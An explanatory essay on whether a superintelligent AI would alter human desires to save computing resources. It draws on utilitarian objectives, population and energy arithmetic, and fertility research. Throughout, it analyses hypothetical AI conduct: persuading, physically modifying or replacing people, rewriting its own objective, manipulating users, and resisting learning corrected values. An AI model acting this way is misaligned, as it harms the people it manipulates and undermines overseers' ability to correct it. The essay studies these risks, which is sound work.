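# Would a superintelligent AI change human desires to save computing resources?

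## What does the question mean, and where does it come from?

A desire can be satisfied by changing the world to fit it or by changing the desire to fit the world. Parents whose child wants an expensive holiday can save up for it or get the child excited about a cheaper one. If either plan works, the child gets the holiday they want.

An artificial intelligence (AI) that looked after a large population could respond to any shortage of resources by finding more or by altering people so that they wanted less. The resource here is compute, meaning the hardware, energy and matter that software needs to run. The usual example of a desire that uses a lot of compute is the desire for children, because every new person adds to demand for as long as they live. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so nobody can yet test by experiment whether one would change human desires to save compute. Any answer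 has to rest on arguments, and on measurements that bear on parts of the question.

### Changing the world and changing the desire

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke defines a preference as satisfied exactly when the world is as the person prefers it to be, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. Zinke uses "preference" and "desire" interchangeably, and the difference doesn't matter here. If Ann would rather have an apple than the banana in her hand, someone can bring her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, someone can give him food or make him want to die, but few people would call those two equally good.

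When the world does not match our desires, most of us assume that the world is the thing to change. A post from Oxford University Press (2015) describes a version of this assumption held by followers of David Hume. In their view, people should revise beliefs that do not fit the world, but desires are beyond rational criticism, so people whose desires do not fit the world should change the world. This advice is about people's own desires. It leaves open what a powerful outsider, such as a superintelligent AI, should do if it wants human desires and the world to match and does not mind which one changes.

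Preference utilitarianism looks like a morality for that outsider. It holds that the right act is the one that maximises the total satisfaction of preferences, so a preference utilitarian choosing between two sites for a park picks the one that gives people more of what they want overall. Zinke observes that this view doesn't favour changing the world over changing people's preferences, since only the total counts. Changing preferences sometimes seems fine. Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a honeymoon. One wants the sea and the other the mountains, money is short, and they insist on going together. A friend who persuades one of them to want what the other wants does both a favour. In this small case of scarcity, changing a desire is the sensible remedy, but Zinke balks at the extreme case, a machine that makes people want the world to be just as it already is.

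People also have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to go on wanting children. Zinke's example is a very strong preference that no neuroscientist tamper with the preference not to commit suicide today. Zinke thinks higher-order preferences fail to protect the desires they are about. Altering only the lower desire would frustrate the higher one, but someone with the power to alter desires could alter the higher one first and the lower one afterwards, and no surviving preference would then be frustrated. A preference that nobody interfere with any preference, including itself, can't be removed without violating it, but in a sum of satisfactions that one violation may weigh little against many gains.

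### From a utilitarian forum to a superintelligent AI

In May 2007, a user called DanielLC raised the question on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe match, DanielLC asked, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?" This question of effort arises even without an AI.

Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 January, considered a superintelligent AI programmed to maximise the satisfaction of everyone who ever exists. Dai saw two bad possible results: the AI might kill everyone now alive and create new people who are easier to please, or it might persuade the living to be happier with things as they are. Dai, who was not a utilitarian, also tried other ways of defining total satisfaction, but these had problems too.

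In one reply, Hal Finney did not find the persuasion so terrible. He wrote that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade human beings, and that there is a long tradition of advice to enjoy life as one finds it. Dai answered that if such limits exist, the AI would modify people physically instead. Much of the later disagreement, like this exchange, is about how much of the danger lies in the contentment itself and how much in the means of producing it.

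The subject came up again on Felicifia a few months later, when ChrisCruise (2010), in *Utilitarianisms fatal flaw*, quoted an objection from the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch argued that people change their preferences and give moral explanations for doing so, and that a morality that starts from preferences cannot account for those explanations. DanielLC replied that we do not have total control over our preferences, which is true of people but less obviously true of a superintelligence that sets out to control human preferences.

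Neither DanielLC's question nor Dai's post mentions a shortage of computers. In both, the universe is simply hard to change.

### Why the scarce resource is compute

Computing resources matter to this question because people might one day live as uploads, or whole-brain emulations, which would be minds copied from biological brains into computers. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the word "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary might write like that person, but they would call it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. Human uploads remain hypothetical. As of September 2025, no method could record the individual spikes of even 90%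 of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Digital minds include uploads as well as minds that developers build from scratch. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) identifies them by observable traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious.

Any such mind would need hardware as people need food and housing. The economist Robin Hanson told Gizmodo that if companies could copy emulated workers quickly, wages would fall to about the cost of renting the hardware plus a share of the cost of training. Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, argues that once minds can copy themselves, selection would mainly favour those that are good at getting and keeping hardware for their copies. Sotala also expects trouble once people can edit their own desires, since anyone could then settle for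 permanent satisfaction, though in that scenario people make the change themselves rather than an AI making it for them.

People with ordinary bodies use compute indirectly, whenever an AI works for them. In June 2026, Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reported a forecast from Brockman, the president of OpenAI, that the world will not have enough compute to meet demand. Brockman has an interest in this forecast because OpenAI sells what compute produces. Shiller, looking as far as 2050, thinks that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that people's interest in having them and comfort with them will matter more. The two views are compatible because Brockman is talking about the work customers would like AI agents to do, and Shiller is talking about how many mind-like systems people will want to run.

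Over a much longer period, chips are no longer the natural unit for measuring resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that goods and services are also the wrong measure for a superintelligence, because its only lasting constraints are available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. If that is right, a wheat field and a data centre draw on the same stock of matter, and supporting even someone who never touches a computer uses matter that could go to computing.

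### People times compute per person

A simple identity keeps the parts of the problem separate:

total demand = number of people × compute wanted per person

People in the AI industry already reason this way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, divides demand into the number of users and the depth of their use. AI agents had 10 or 20 million users, compared with about a billion for ChatGPT. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he called one dedicated graphics chip per person "a good baseline". That would take eight billion chips for eight billion people, about 160 times the 50 million at the upper end of what he thought more realistic (10 million or 50 million, perhaps a little more).

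Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, approaches the same relation from the supply side. Let a civilisation have total power P, in watts. Let it spend a fraction f of this on computing, and let its machines perform η operations for each joule of energy. It can then perform fPη operations per second. If N people each want c operations per second, everyone can have what they want only as long as

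N × c ≤ f × P × η

The three terms on the right are facts about the world. An AI can raise them by capturing more energy, diverting energy from other uses or building better chips. The two terms on the left depend largely on what people want, so an AI could lower them by changing human desires instead of supplying more computing to serve those desires.

Nobody knows c for an upload. An investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy drew on more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Sharma finds estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and takes 10¹⁶ as a central value. At that value, today's 8.1 billion people would need about 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second as uploads, not counting the computation needed to simulate a world for them to live in. This figure also leaves out memory and the connections between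 processors, which Zanichelli and colleagues report have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain.

Most desires affect c, the computing needed to run each person. Someone who takes up mountaineering in a finely simulated mountain range takes more computing to run, but the increase is limited to one person and ends when the hobby does. The desire for children increases N, the number of people, and the children may want children too.

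Suppose each woman has m children, half of them daughters, and all of them grow up. Each generation is then m/2 times as large as the one before. With three children per woman, the tenth generation of descendants is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as large as the original one. If a one-time change in tastes instead made each person's desires take a hundred times as much computing to satisfy, population growth would overtake that increase after about eleven generations and continue. With two children per woman, generations stay the same size, and with fewer they shrink.

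That reasoning assumes that old generations die, but uploads don't have to. If nobody dies, N includes every generation, so even two children per woman add another full generation each time, and the total levels off only when women have fewer than two. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) also point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with spare hardware can copy software almost at once, whereas a human baby takes nine months. Growth that would take people several centuries might take uploads a fraction of one human lifetime.

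Would people who had become software still want children? Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a similar question in *A lot of people want kids*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and protects the child from every illness. They expect that many parents would be delighted, and conclude that people want children and families but care little about passing on genes. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has surveyed parents about it. If they are right, the desire for children does not depend on biology and could well survive a move into software. It would lead to compounding population growth only if each new generation also had the desire and acted on it, and birth rates are now falling.

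### Four kinds of AI

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* uses a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and explicitly includes talking people into things they would not otherwise do. A program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify, but one that could also plan better than any general and argue better than any lawyer would be getting close.

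An AI's objective is the quantity it acts to maximise, such as the number of games a chess program wins. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps achieve another, as a traveller wants money to buy a ticket. Saving compute is an instrumental goal for almost any AI, and changing human desires would be a means to that goal. The answer therefore depends on what the AI would use the saved compute for, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of AI.

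The AI in Dai's post is a preference maximiser, which means its objective is to maximise the total satisfaction of preferences. Its objective doesn't include preserving the desires people have now, and other desires could take far less computing to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a digital mind designed to prefer that at least fourteen stars exist.

A value-following AI is the goal of value learning, which means designing an AI to learn what people want and act on that instead of on a fixed list of goals. A modest example is a kitchen robot that learns a family's tastes from what they leave on their plates. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a far more ambitious one on their website, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. It is an AI motivated to "do what we mean", which would aim at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and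 knew more. They think humanity could build this in principle, but call it a pipe dream with present methods. Such an AI would respect people's wish to keep their desires, provided it had learned of the wish and had not talked them out of it.

An AI might care about people, but too little or in a distorted way. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might preserve humanity in an edited form that it prefers, much as conservationists might edit the mosquitoes that kill children. It might let people grow and change while steering the change towards its own odd preferences. Or it might decide that it cannot spare much matter for humans and digitise all their brains, which comes closest to a motive of saving compute. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect reality to be stranger.

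An indifferent AI gives no weight to human desires. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Such an AI gains nothing from human contentment in itself, but it could still gain from changing what people want while they hold resources it could use or can switch it off.

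## Could human demand grow large enough to matter to a superintelligence?

Changing human desires can save an AI only the resources it would have used to satisfy them, and at present that amount is tiny by astronomical standards. People use about 600 exajoules of energy a year, which is roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 2,400 watts per person. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Astronomers calculate this by measuring the sunlight that crosses each square metre at Earth's distance (about 1,360 watts) and multiplying by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit.

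The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times what humanity uses. If everyone alive wanted a million times as much energy as they use now, they would still need only about one part in 19 million of the Sun's output. An AI that could collect most of the Sun's light would save almost nothing by changing the desires of a population that stayed the same size.

Growth could make the share matter. Demand that grows by a fraction g each year multiplies by R after

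ln R ÷ ln(1 + g) years

The Sun's total output is 1.9 × 10¹³ times current human demand (R). If demand grows 1% a year, it will reach that output in about 3,100 years. If it doubles every year, as it might among minds that copy themselves, it will take about 44 years. An AI confined to Earth would run short much sooner, because the sunlight reaching the planet is only about 8,500 times current human energy use. Demand would reach that limit in about 900 years at 1% growth, or 13 years if it doubled every year.

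Neither rate is a forecast. With 30 years between generations, growth of 1% a year requires about 2.7 children per woman, which is more than the world average today. Better chips would postpone the date, but getting a million times as much computing from each joule would offset only 20 doublings. That is a delay of 20 years if demand doubles yearly, or about 1,400 years if it grows 1% a year.

### Why expansion into space cannot keep up

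A superintelligence could expand beyond one star, but its machines couldn't travel faster than light. After t years, they could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, and the volume of that sphere grows as t³. A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially. A commenter in *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, noted that exponential growth eventually exceeds any polynomial growth, such as t³.

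A volume that grows as t³ has an annual growth rate of about 3/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began. That rate is 10% after 30 years, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. A population growing at a steady 1% a year therefore grows more slowly than the volume for the first 300 years and faster after that.

Near the Sun there is about one star for every 250 cubic light-years. Make the generous assumptions that stars are this dense in all directions, that each is as bright as the Sun, and that machines to collect their light start spreading today at the speed of light. Demand growing at 1% a year would then exceed supply after about 5,200 years, with 2.4 billion stars in reach, compared with 3,100 years for the Sun alone. If demand doubled every year, colonising the stars would delay the shortfall by 12 years.

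Competition could leave even fewer resources for what people want. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) discusses Robin Hanson's worry that rival colonists would evolve to use nearly all the resources they reach to colonise faster. A superintelligence with no rivals could avoid that race, but the speed of light would still limit how fast it could expand.

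The number of children people would have if nothing stopped them can exceed what their resources can support. Because no population grows past its resources, wishes then go unmet, people die, an authority limits births, or people come to want fewer children.

### How many children is too many?

Whether demand has a limit at all can depend on a very small difference in family size. Take 10 billion people who never die, and let every two of them have m children on average over their lives. The generations, each still m/2 times the size of the last, add up to

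10 billion × (1 + m/2 + (m/2)² + (m/2)³ + …)

When m is below 2, this sum never exceeds 10 billion ÷ (1 − m/2), however many generations follow.

| Average children per couple | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 38 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| 1.99 | 107 billion | 0.79 trillion | 1.99 trillion | 2 trillion |
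| 2 | 110 billion | 1.01 trillion | 10 trillion | none |
| 2.1 | 142 billion | 27 trillion | 3 × 10³² | none |

At 1.99 children per couple, the population never exceeds 200 times its starting size, or 2 trillion people. If each person used 2,400 watts, they would need about one part in 78 billion of the Sun's output. At 2.1 children per couple, the population would need the Sun's entire output after about 560 generations, or 17,000 years if a generation takes 30 years. The average would fall from 2.1 to 1.99 if about one couple in nine had one fewer child. An AI that wanted to keep demand finite would therefore not have to weaken most people's desire for children.

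In the table, a population averaging 2.1 children is only a third larger after ten generations than one averaging 1.99, so an AI planning three centuries ahead would have little to gain from the lower average.

A harder problem is what m means for people who never die. Someone who wants two children in an eighty-year life may want another after a thousand years. If every couple had just one child per millennium, and their children did the same, the population would grow by half each millennium and need the whole Sun within about 75,000 years. To keep the total finite, people would at some point have to stop having children permanently.

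### Minds that copy themselves

Digital minds could bring these dates much closer. Shulman and Bostrom argue that manufacturers could build hardware quickly as long as the minds running on it earned enough to pay for it. The number of minds could then grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint stopped it. Shulman's earlier paper describes the market behind Hanson's forecast of falling wages, in which somebody profits by making another copy of a skilled emulation as long as it earns more than its hardware costs to rent. Shulman writes that standard economic models suggest such an economy might double every few weeks. If energy demand doubled every month, it would grow from today's level to the Sun's output in under four years, provided anyone could build the collectors that fast.

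This growth could happen without anyone wanting a child. A company that copies its best accountant a thousand times does it to make money. Removing the desire for children wouldn't remove that motive, so an AI trying to limit this kind of growth would have to change what owners and employers want, or what the law lets them do.

Desires affect total demand when every new mind is given resources. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's argument that if humans, emulations or other AIs receive resources from a common pool when they come into existence, their numbers will probably rise until resources run out, because selection favours whoever reproduces most. For example, a pool might give each new mind a unit of compute, and only one of 1,000 minds might make copies. If that mind's line doubles every month, after ten months it has 1,024 members and draws more from the pool than everyone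 else combined. Bostrom's remedy is to have parents provide for their copies from their own resources. A mind that owns 1,024 units can still create 1,023 copies, but each member of the family then has one unit and nobody outside it has any less.

This matters for an AI that tries to give everybody what they want, because such an AI is itself a common pool. Shulman and Bostrom say that with population growth of this kind, claims on transfer payments would be "effectively insatiable". They also expect digital minds to need few resources, and imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year. Each digital mind would then use 1/120 as much energy as a human, but seven doublings of the digital population would use up that saving.

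Compute per mind could rise as well. Faster hardware would let a digital mind experience more subjective time per calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom think speeds thousands of times the human rate are likely to be possible. Up to a point, running twice as fast takes about twice the hardware. A childless upload who wanted to live a thousand subjective years in each calendar year could use as much compute as a thousand uploads running at human speed. But like any other rise in compute per person, this growth does not compound, and it stops at the limits of the technology.

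The Malthusian outcome depends on nobody being able to prevent it. Shulman thinks emulations might be able to set up a single global authority to police reproduction, partly because copies of one trusted mind could staff the inspectorate. A superintelligence powerful enough to change everyone's desires could presumably police reproduction too, so it is less clear that it would need to change desires, even if demand would otherwise explode.

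### Birth rates are already falling

The argument so far assumes that people will keep wanting more than two children, but much of the world has stopped having that many. Replacement fertility, the average number of children per woman at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.1 where few people die young. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives world fertility as 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The accompanying press release, *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024), projects that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. That is 700 million fewer people in 2100 than the UN expected a decade earlier.

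The fall may be faster than that. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably below replacement already. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 after correcting for recent birth registrations, against a global replacement level of about 2.20. They acknowledge that this gap is within measurement error and give more weight to the direction of the trend. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at around 9 billion in about 2056. Of the 236 country trends they estimated, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that recent births in 37 countries were 9.3% below the UN's projections.

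Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also guess where fertility might settle: near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America, perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and 1.8 in very religious societies, which they think are probably the only ones that could sustain that rate. These rates are all below 2, so by the formula for people who never die, the East Asian population would at most double, and even the very religious societies would stay below ten times their starting size. At these rates, demand from extra people would remain negligible compared with the Sun's output, and an AI would have no reason to interfere.

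Fertility may not recover unless what drives it changes. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) found that where cohort birth rates have fallen low, they have not rebounded. Cohort rates count the children that women born in a given period have over their whole lives, whereas annual rates can jump when people merely have children earlier or later. Geruso and Spears expect low fertility to last.

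People also show little sign of wanting as many children as they could have. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that sperm banks have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants never used their power to father thousands of children.

Births are an imperfect guide to desires, however. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap". If they are right, some people have small families because of careers, long education and the cost of raising each child. A superintelligence that served people well might remove those obstacles, and births could then rise towards the number people had wanted. The two economists name AI as something that could change the trend. The low fertility of 2026 is better evidence of what people choose under today's conditions than of what they would ask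 of a machine that could pay for everything.

### Selection for wanting children

Selection is the other threat to the comfortable forecast. People who want large families have more children, and if those children tend to share the desire, it should become more common. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) tried to estimate how quickly this would happen. They used heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Estimates for fertility in modern populations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. One American study they cite found heritabilities from 0.24 to 0.76 for the desires, ideals and expectations behind family size, so wanting children may be at least as heritable as having them.

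Collins and Page's model starts from the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. If one woman has four children and another has none, the average is two, but every child grew up in a family of four. The gap in this example is two children, but under the distribution Collins and Page assume, it is always exactly one. Fertility then rises each generation by the gap multiplied by the heritability of fertility. With a heritability of 0.3, that adds 0.3 children per woman every generation in countries that have already moved to small families.

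They used this rule instead of the UN's assumption that fertility in such countries fluctuates around a long-term average. This raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. The chance that the population would stabilise this century fell below 5%. In North America, projected fertility rose to 2.67, close to the 2.7 that produces growth of 1% a year.

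The UN now expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, fewer than Collins and Page projected even without heritability. Their figure for the heritability of fertility may also be too high. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15 from a study that controlled carefully for outside influences, which would halve the rise in fertility per generation.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. In Collins and Page's model, fertility in countries with small families can only rise, yet in developed countries it fell for half a century. Arenberg and colleagues also found it falling in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in all 16 groups they examined within India, including those with the most children. If even the most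 fertile groups end up below replacement, their descendants will come to make up most of the population, but the population will still shrink.

Suppose one group does stay above replacement. Its children may still grow up to want small families. Arenberg and colleagues divide women into a high-fertility type with F daughters each, where F is more than 1, and a low-fertility type with fewer than 1. A daughter of the high type keeps her mother's type with probability p. If daughters of the low type never switch, the high type dies out whenever

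p × F < 1

In their worked example, some daughters do switch types. High-type women have 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% are also high types. Low-type women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25% become high types. Family size runs strongly in families, but the population still declines by about 1.3% a generation. If 82% of the high type's daughters kept their mothers' preferences instead, and nothing else changed, the population would grow forever. An AI with influence over how children grow up could make such a population grow or shrink with a change that few parents would notice.

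Researchers disagree about where real populations lie. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, built a model of how parents pass on culture and fitted it to American and world data. In their simulations, religious groups that have many children and keep most of them in the faith make up a growing share of the population, and the total grows. Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, found in data from 40 developing countries that the link between parents' and children's fertility breaks down when birth rates start to fall but strengthens later. Arenberg and colleagues note that any effect of this link on average fertility has been small so far.

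In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson is suspicious of the claim that selection will reverse the decline now, since it did not reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. One of the two researchers behind the heritability model replied that the question was fair, but that cultural explanations must show how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates with every generation. Nobody has yet shown this or observed the predicted reversal. For biological humans, the measured decline seems a better guide than the predicted rebound over the next century or two, but it would be rash to rely on it over the thousands of years that growth would need to strain a star's resources.

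Selection is more likely to prevail among uploads, because most of Arenberg and colleagues' case rests on imperfect inheritance, and a copied mind begins with all the preferences of the original. Copies' preferences may diverge as they gain experience, but Shulman describes how a lineage could prevent this by regularly replacing its members with fresh copies from a saved state. That would bring p close to 1, and the lineage would then grow whenever its members made more than one lasting copy each. Suppose that among 10 billion uploads only one in a million wanted to multiply, and that these 10,000 doubled their numbers every year. In 20 years they would outnumber everyone else. If an AI tried to contain demand by changing desires, lowering the average would not be enough, because a single lineage that it missed could restart the growth.

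## Which goals would give an AI a reason to change what people want?

An AI that tries to satisfy people's desires has a reason to change them only if its objective measures satisfaction by the desires people end up with, rather than the ones they started with. "Maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences" can mean either, and a designer who wrote it might not notice the ambiguity.

### Three ways to say whose desires count

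Dai wrote out three objectives. Let w stand for a whole history of the world, past and future. Then

U(w) = the total satisfaction, in w, of everyone who ever exists in w

An AI with this objective compares whole histories, each with its own people and their desires. It could therefore bring about either result that Dai feared, by picking a history in which living people come to want something else or one in which it kills and replaces them. The dead would still count because they existed, but the loss from their frustrated desires is limited, so the AI could outweigh it by creating enough new people whose desires are satisfied.

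Dai's first repair, U', counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. New people then add nothing to the score, so the AI gains nothing by replacing anyone. Dai thought this dealt with persuasion too, but that works only if the AI also uses the desires those people have at that moment. Otherwise it can keep the same people and change what they want. Even when the people are fixed, the goal has to specify which of their preferences to serve. A commenter on Dai's post gave the example of heroin addicts, who really do prefer heroin to a normal life while the addiction lasts.

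Even with the desires fixed in this way, U' is unstable because it changes as people are born and die. Suppose ten people alive today want a forest left standing, and a hundred people in the next century will want houses there instead. If the AI keeps U', it will eventually clear the forest and satisfy none of today's ten. That outcome is bad by its current objective, and the AI can prevent it by rewriting itself to serve today's ten forever. Dai calls the rewritten objective U''. It counts only the people who existed at T₀, the moment of the rewriting.

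The AI could also save the forest by raising the next generation to love forests, or by ensuring that few people are born. U' therefore gives an AI a reason to shape desires too, but the aim here is to keep new people's desires in line with the old ones, however many resources those take to satisfy.

Another commenter objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself like this. U' varies with time and U'' doesn't, so they are different functions, and "current utility function" is ambiguous. A designer could remove the ambiguity by having the AI serve whoever is alive at each date and weight every date equally. Freezing the list would then lower the score at later dates, so the AI would leave its objective alone. But the score would now depend on people's later desires, which the AI could influence, so it would again have a reason to persuade people, as it did under U.

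Under U'' the AI gains nothing by changing the minds of the people on its list, since it goes on serving the desires they had at T₀. This puts later generations at a disadvantage, because they count only as far as people on the list care about them. One commenter thought it lucky that many people now alive do care. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) notes that sensible people today would not want to copy the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slavery and gladiators. An AI with a list from that century would still serve those preferences, including the desire for gladiator fights. Russell compares freezing the preferences of 2019 to writing a constitution that allows no amendments.

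Earlier preferences sometimes should take priority. In a legend that Russell retells, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas once he hears the Sirens, whose song lures ships onto the rocks. Always following the latest preferences would mean untying him. But earlier preferences shouldn't always take priority either, because that would have kept gladiator fights going.

U'' also does not protect people born after T₀ from persuasion. Their desires add nothing to the score, but the compute they use could go to people on the list. If they own that compute, the AI would have a reason to talk them out of wanting it.

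Dai also mentioned an approach by Robin Hanson that counts the preferences of everyone who could possibly exist. An AI can't change who could exist, so it would gain nothing by persuading or replacing people. But a commenter pointed out that every possible set of preferences has an exact opposite, so if all sets have equal weight, they cancel. Every history then gets the same score, and the AI has no reason to do anything. Dai agreed that this left the idea incomplete.

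### Ten people who want thirty children

How an AI scores the satisfaction of desires matters as much as whose desires it counts. Suppose ten people each want three children, and supporting each child takes one of the ten available units of compute. If we leave aside the children's own desires for now, there are thirty desires, one for each wanted child, and each child these people have satisfies one.

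The AI could use all ten units to build ten digital children. It could instead use one unit to persuade everyone to want only one child, and build nine children with the rest. Or it could use one unit to give each person a hundred extra desires that are already satisfied, such as a desire for the Moon to orbit the Earth, and again build nine children.

| Plan | Satisfied desires | Satisfied minus frustrated | Share of desires satisfied | Original desires satisfied |
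|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build ten children | 10 | −10 | 33% | 10 |
| Persuade everyone to want one child, build nine | 9 | 8 | 90% | 9 |
| Add 100 easy desires per person, build nine | 1,009 | 988 | 98% | 9 |

If only satisfied desires count, persuading people to want fewer children lowers the score, because removing a desire adds nothing and the persuasion uses a unit that could have supported a child. The AI can raise the score about a hundredfold by giving people more desires that are easy to satisfy, but this doesn't lower demand, because everybody still wants three children.

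If frustrated desires lower the score, persuasion scores higher than building ten children, because it removes twenty desires the AI couldn't satisfy. Adding easily satisfied desires still scores far higher than persuasion, because the AI can add any number of them.

The share of desires satisfied can't exceed 100%. Russell mentions a similar scale as one way to compare people, with 0 for immediate death and 1 for the happiest possible life. On such a scale, adding easy desires can't raise anyone's score above the maximum. The AI can reach the maximum, however, by persuading nine people to want one child and the tenth to want none. Nine children then satisfy 100% of desires, compared with 98% when the AI adds easy ones. This scoring looks fair because nobody can count for more by wanting more, but it also gives the AI its clearest reason to make people want less.

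If T₀ were today, U'' would score plans by the original thirty desires. By that standard, the best plan is to build ten children and leave everyone's mind unchanged.

This assumes that compute is scarce. With forty units, the AI could build all thirty children. Persuading people to want only ten would then cut its score from 30 to 10, whether or not frustrated desires count against it. Persuasion would help only if the AI had to serve people first and had its own use for the leftover compute. Building thirty children would leave it ten units, while persuading each person to want only one child would leave it 29. An AI that was free to ignore people could keep all forty without persuading anyone. So an AI has a reason to lower demand only if frustrated desires count against its score, or if it has another use for compute that it would otherwise have to spend on people.

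### More people or fewer?

Under U, the children's own desires count as well. Suppose each child has k more satisfied desires than frustrated ones over a lifetime. If we score each option by satisfied minus frustrated desires, building ten children scores −10 + 10k, and persuading people to want one child and building nine scores 8 + 9k. Building ten scores higher whenever k is more than 18, which seems easy to reach over a whole life. It would be odd for an AI that adds up everyone's satisfaction to remove the desire for children, because that desire brings more people into the sum.

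The answer changes if the AI maximises average rather than total satisfaction. Suppose 100 units of compute are split equally among some number of minds, and each mind's satisfaction is the square root of its compute, so each extra unit adds less than the last. Four minds would get 25 units each, for a satisfaction of 5 each and 20 in total. A hundred minds would get one unit each, for a satisfaction of 1 each and 100 in total. An AI that maximises the total would fill its hardware with people and reduce their desires to ones that take little compute to satisfy. An AI that maximises the average would prefer the four minds, so it would have a reason to weaken the desire for children.

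Philosophers call the crowded outcome the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell recounts how Derek Parfit reached it. If we compare populations by adding up happiness, then for any population of very happy people, one twice as large whose members are slightly less happy is better. Repeating the step leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Russell suspects that the theory lacks basic axioms for comparing populations of different sizes. He thinks it is important to find them before machines start to weigh plans that change how many people exist, such as China's one-child policy.

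Dai's U is a total. If an AI with that objective wanted to economise, expensive hobbies would be a better target than parenthood.

### When the AI learns its goal from people

A value-following AI, whose objective is to provide whatever people turn out to want, could also meet that objective by making people want things that are easier to provide. Similarly, a cook told to serve the guests' favourite dish could follow the instructions either by learning to make soufflé or by persuading the guests to prefer toast, which is easier to make.

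According to a familiar argument in AI safety, an AI will protect its own objective, because a later version of itself with a different objective would serve the current one badly. This argument doesn't give the AI a reason to protect human desires. Its objective only refers to them, so it stays the same when they change, just as an instruction to cook the guests' favourite dish stays the same when their favourite changes. The AI also has something to gain from changing them, since simple desires are easier to learn without mistakes and desires that need few resources are easier to satisfy.

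Russell sees this incentive in the programs that select what people see on social media. A program that maximises clicks can learn what each user likes to click on, but it can also make users more predictable. Russell argues that this pushes people towards extreme political views, because people who hold such views tend to click more predictably. The program has no concept of politics or persuasion and only needs to learn which selections lead to more clicks later.

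Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) analyzes when an agent gains by interfering with what it learns about values. In the main example, an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before choosing.

An agent that judges its future by its present values resists learning better ones. In this example, the agent presently values each cake and each death at 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or to cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is only 1, so it won't ask.

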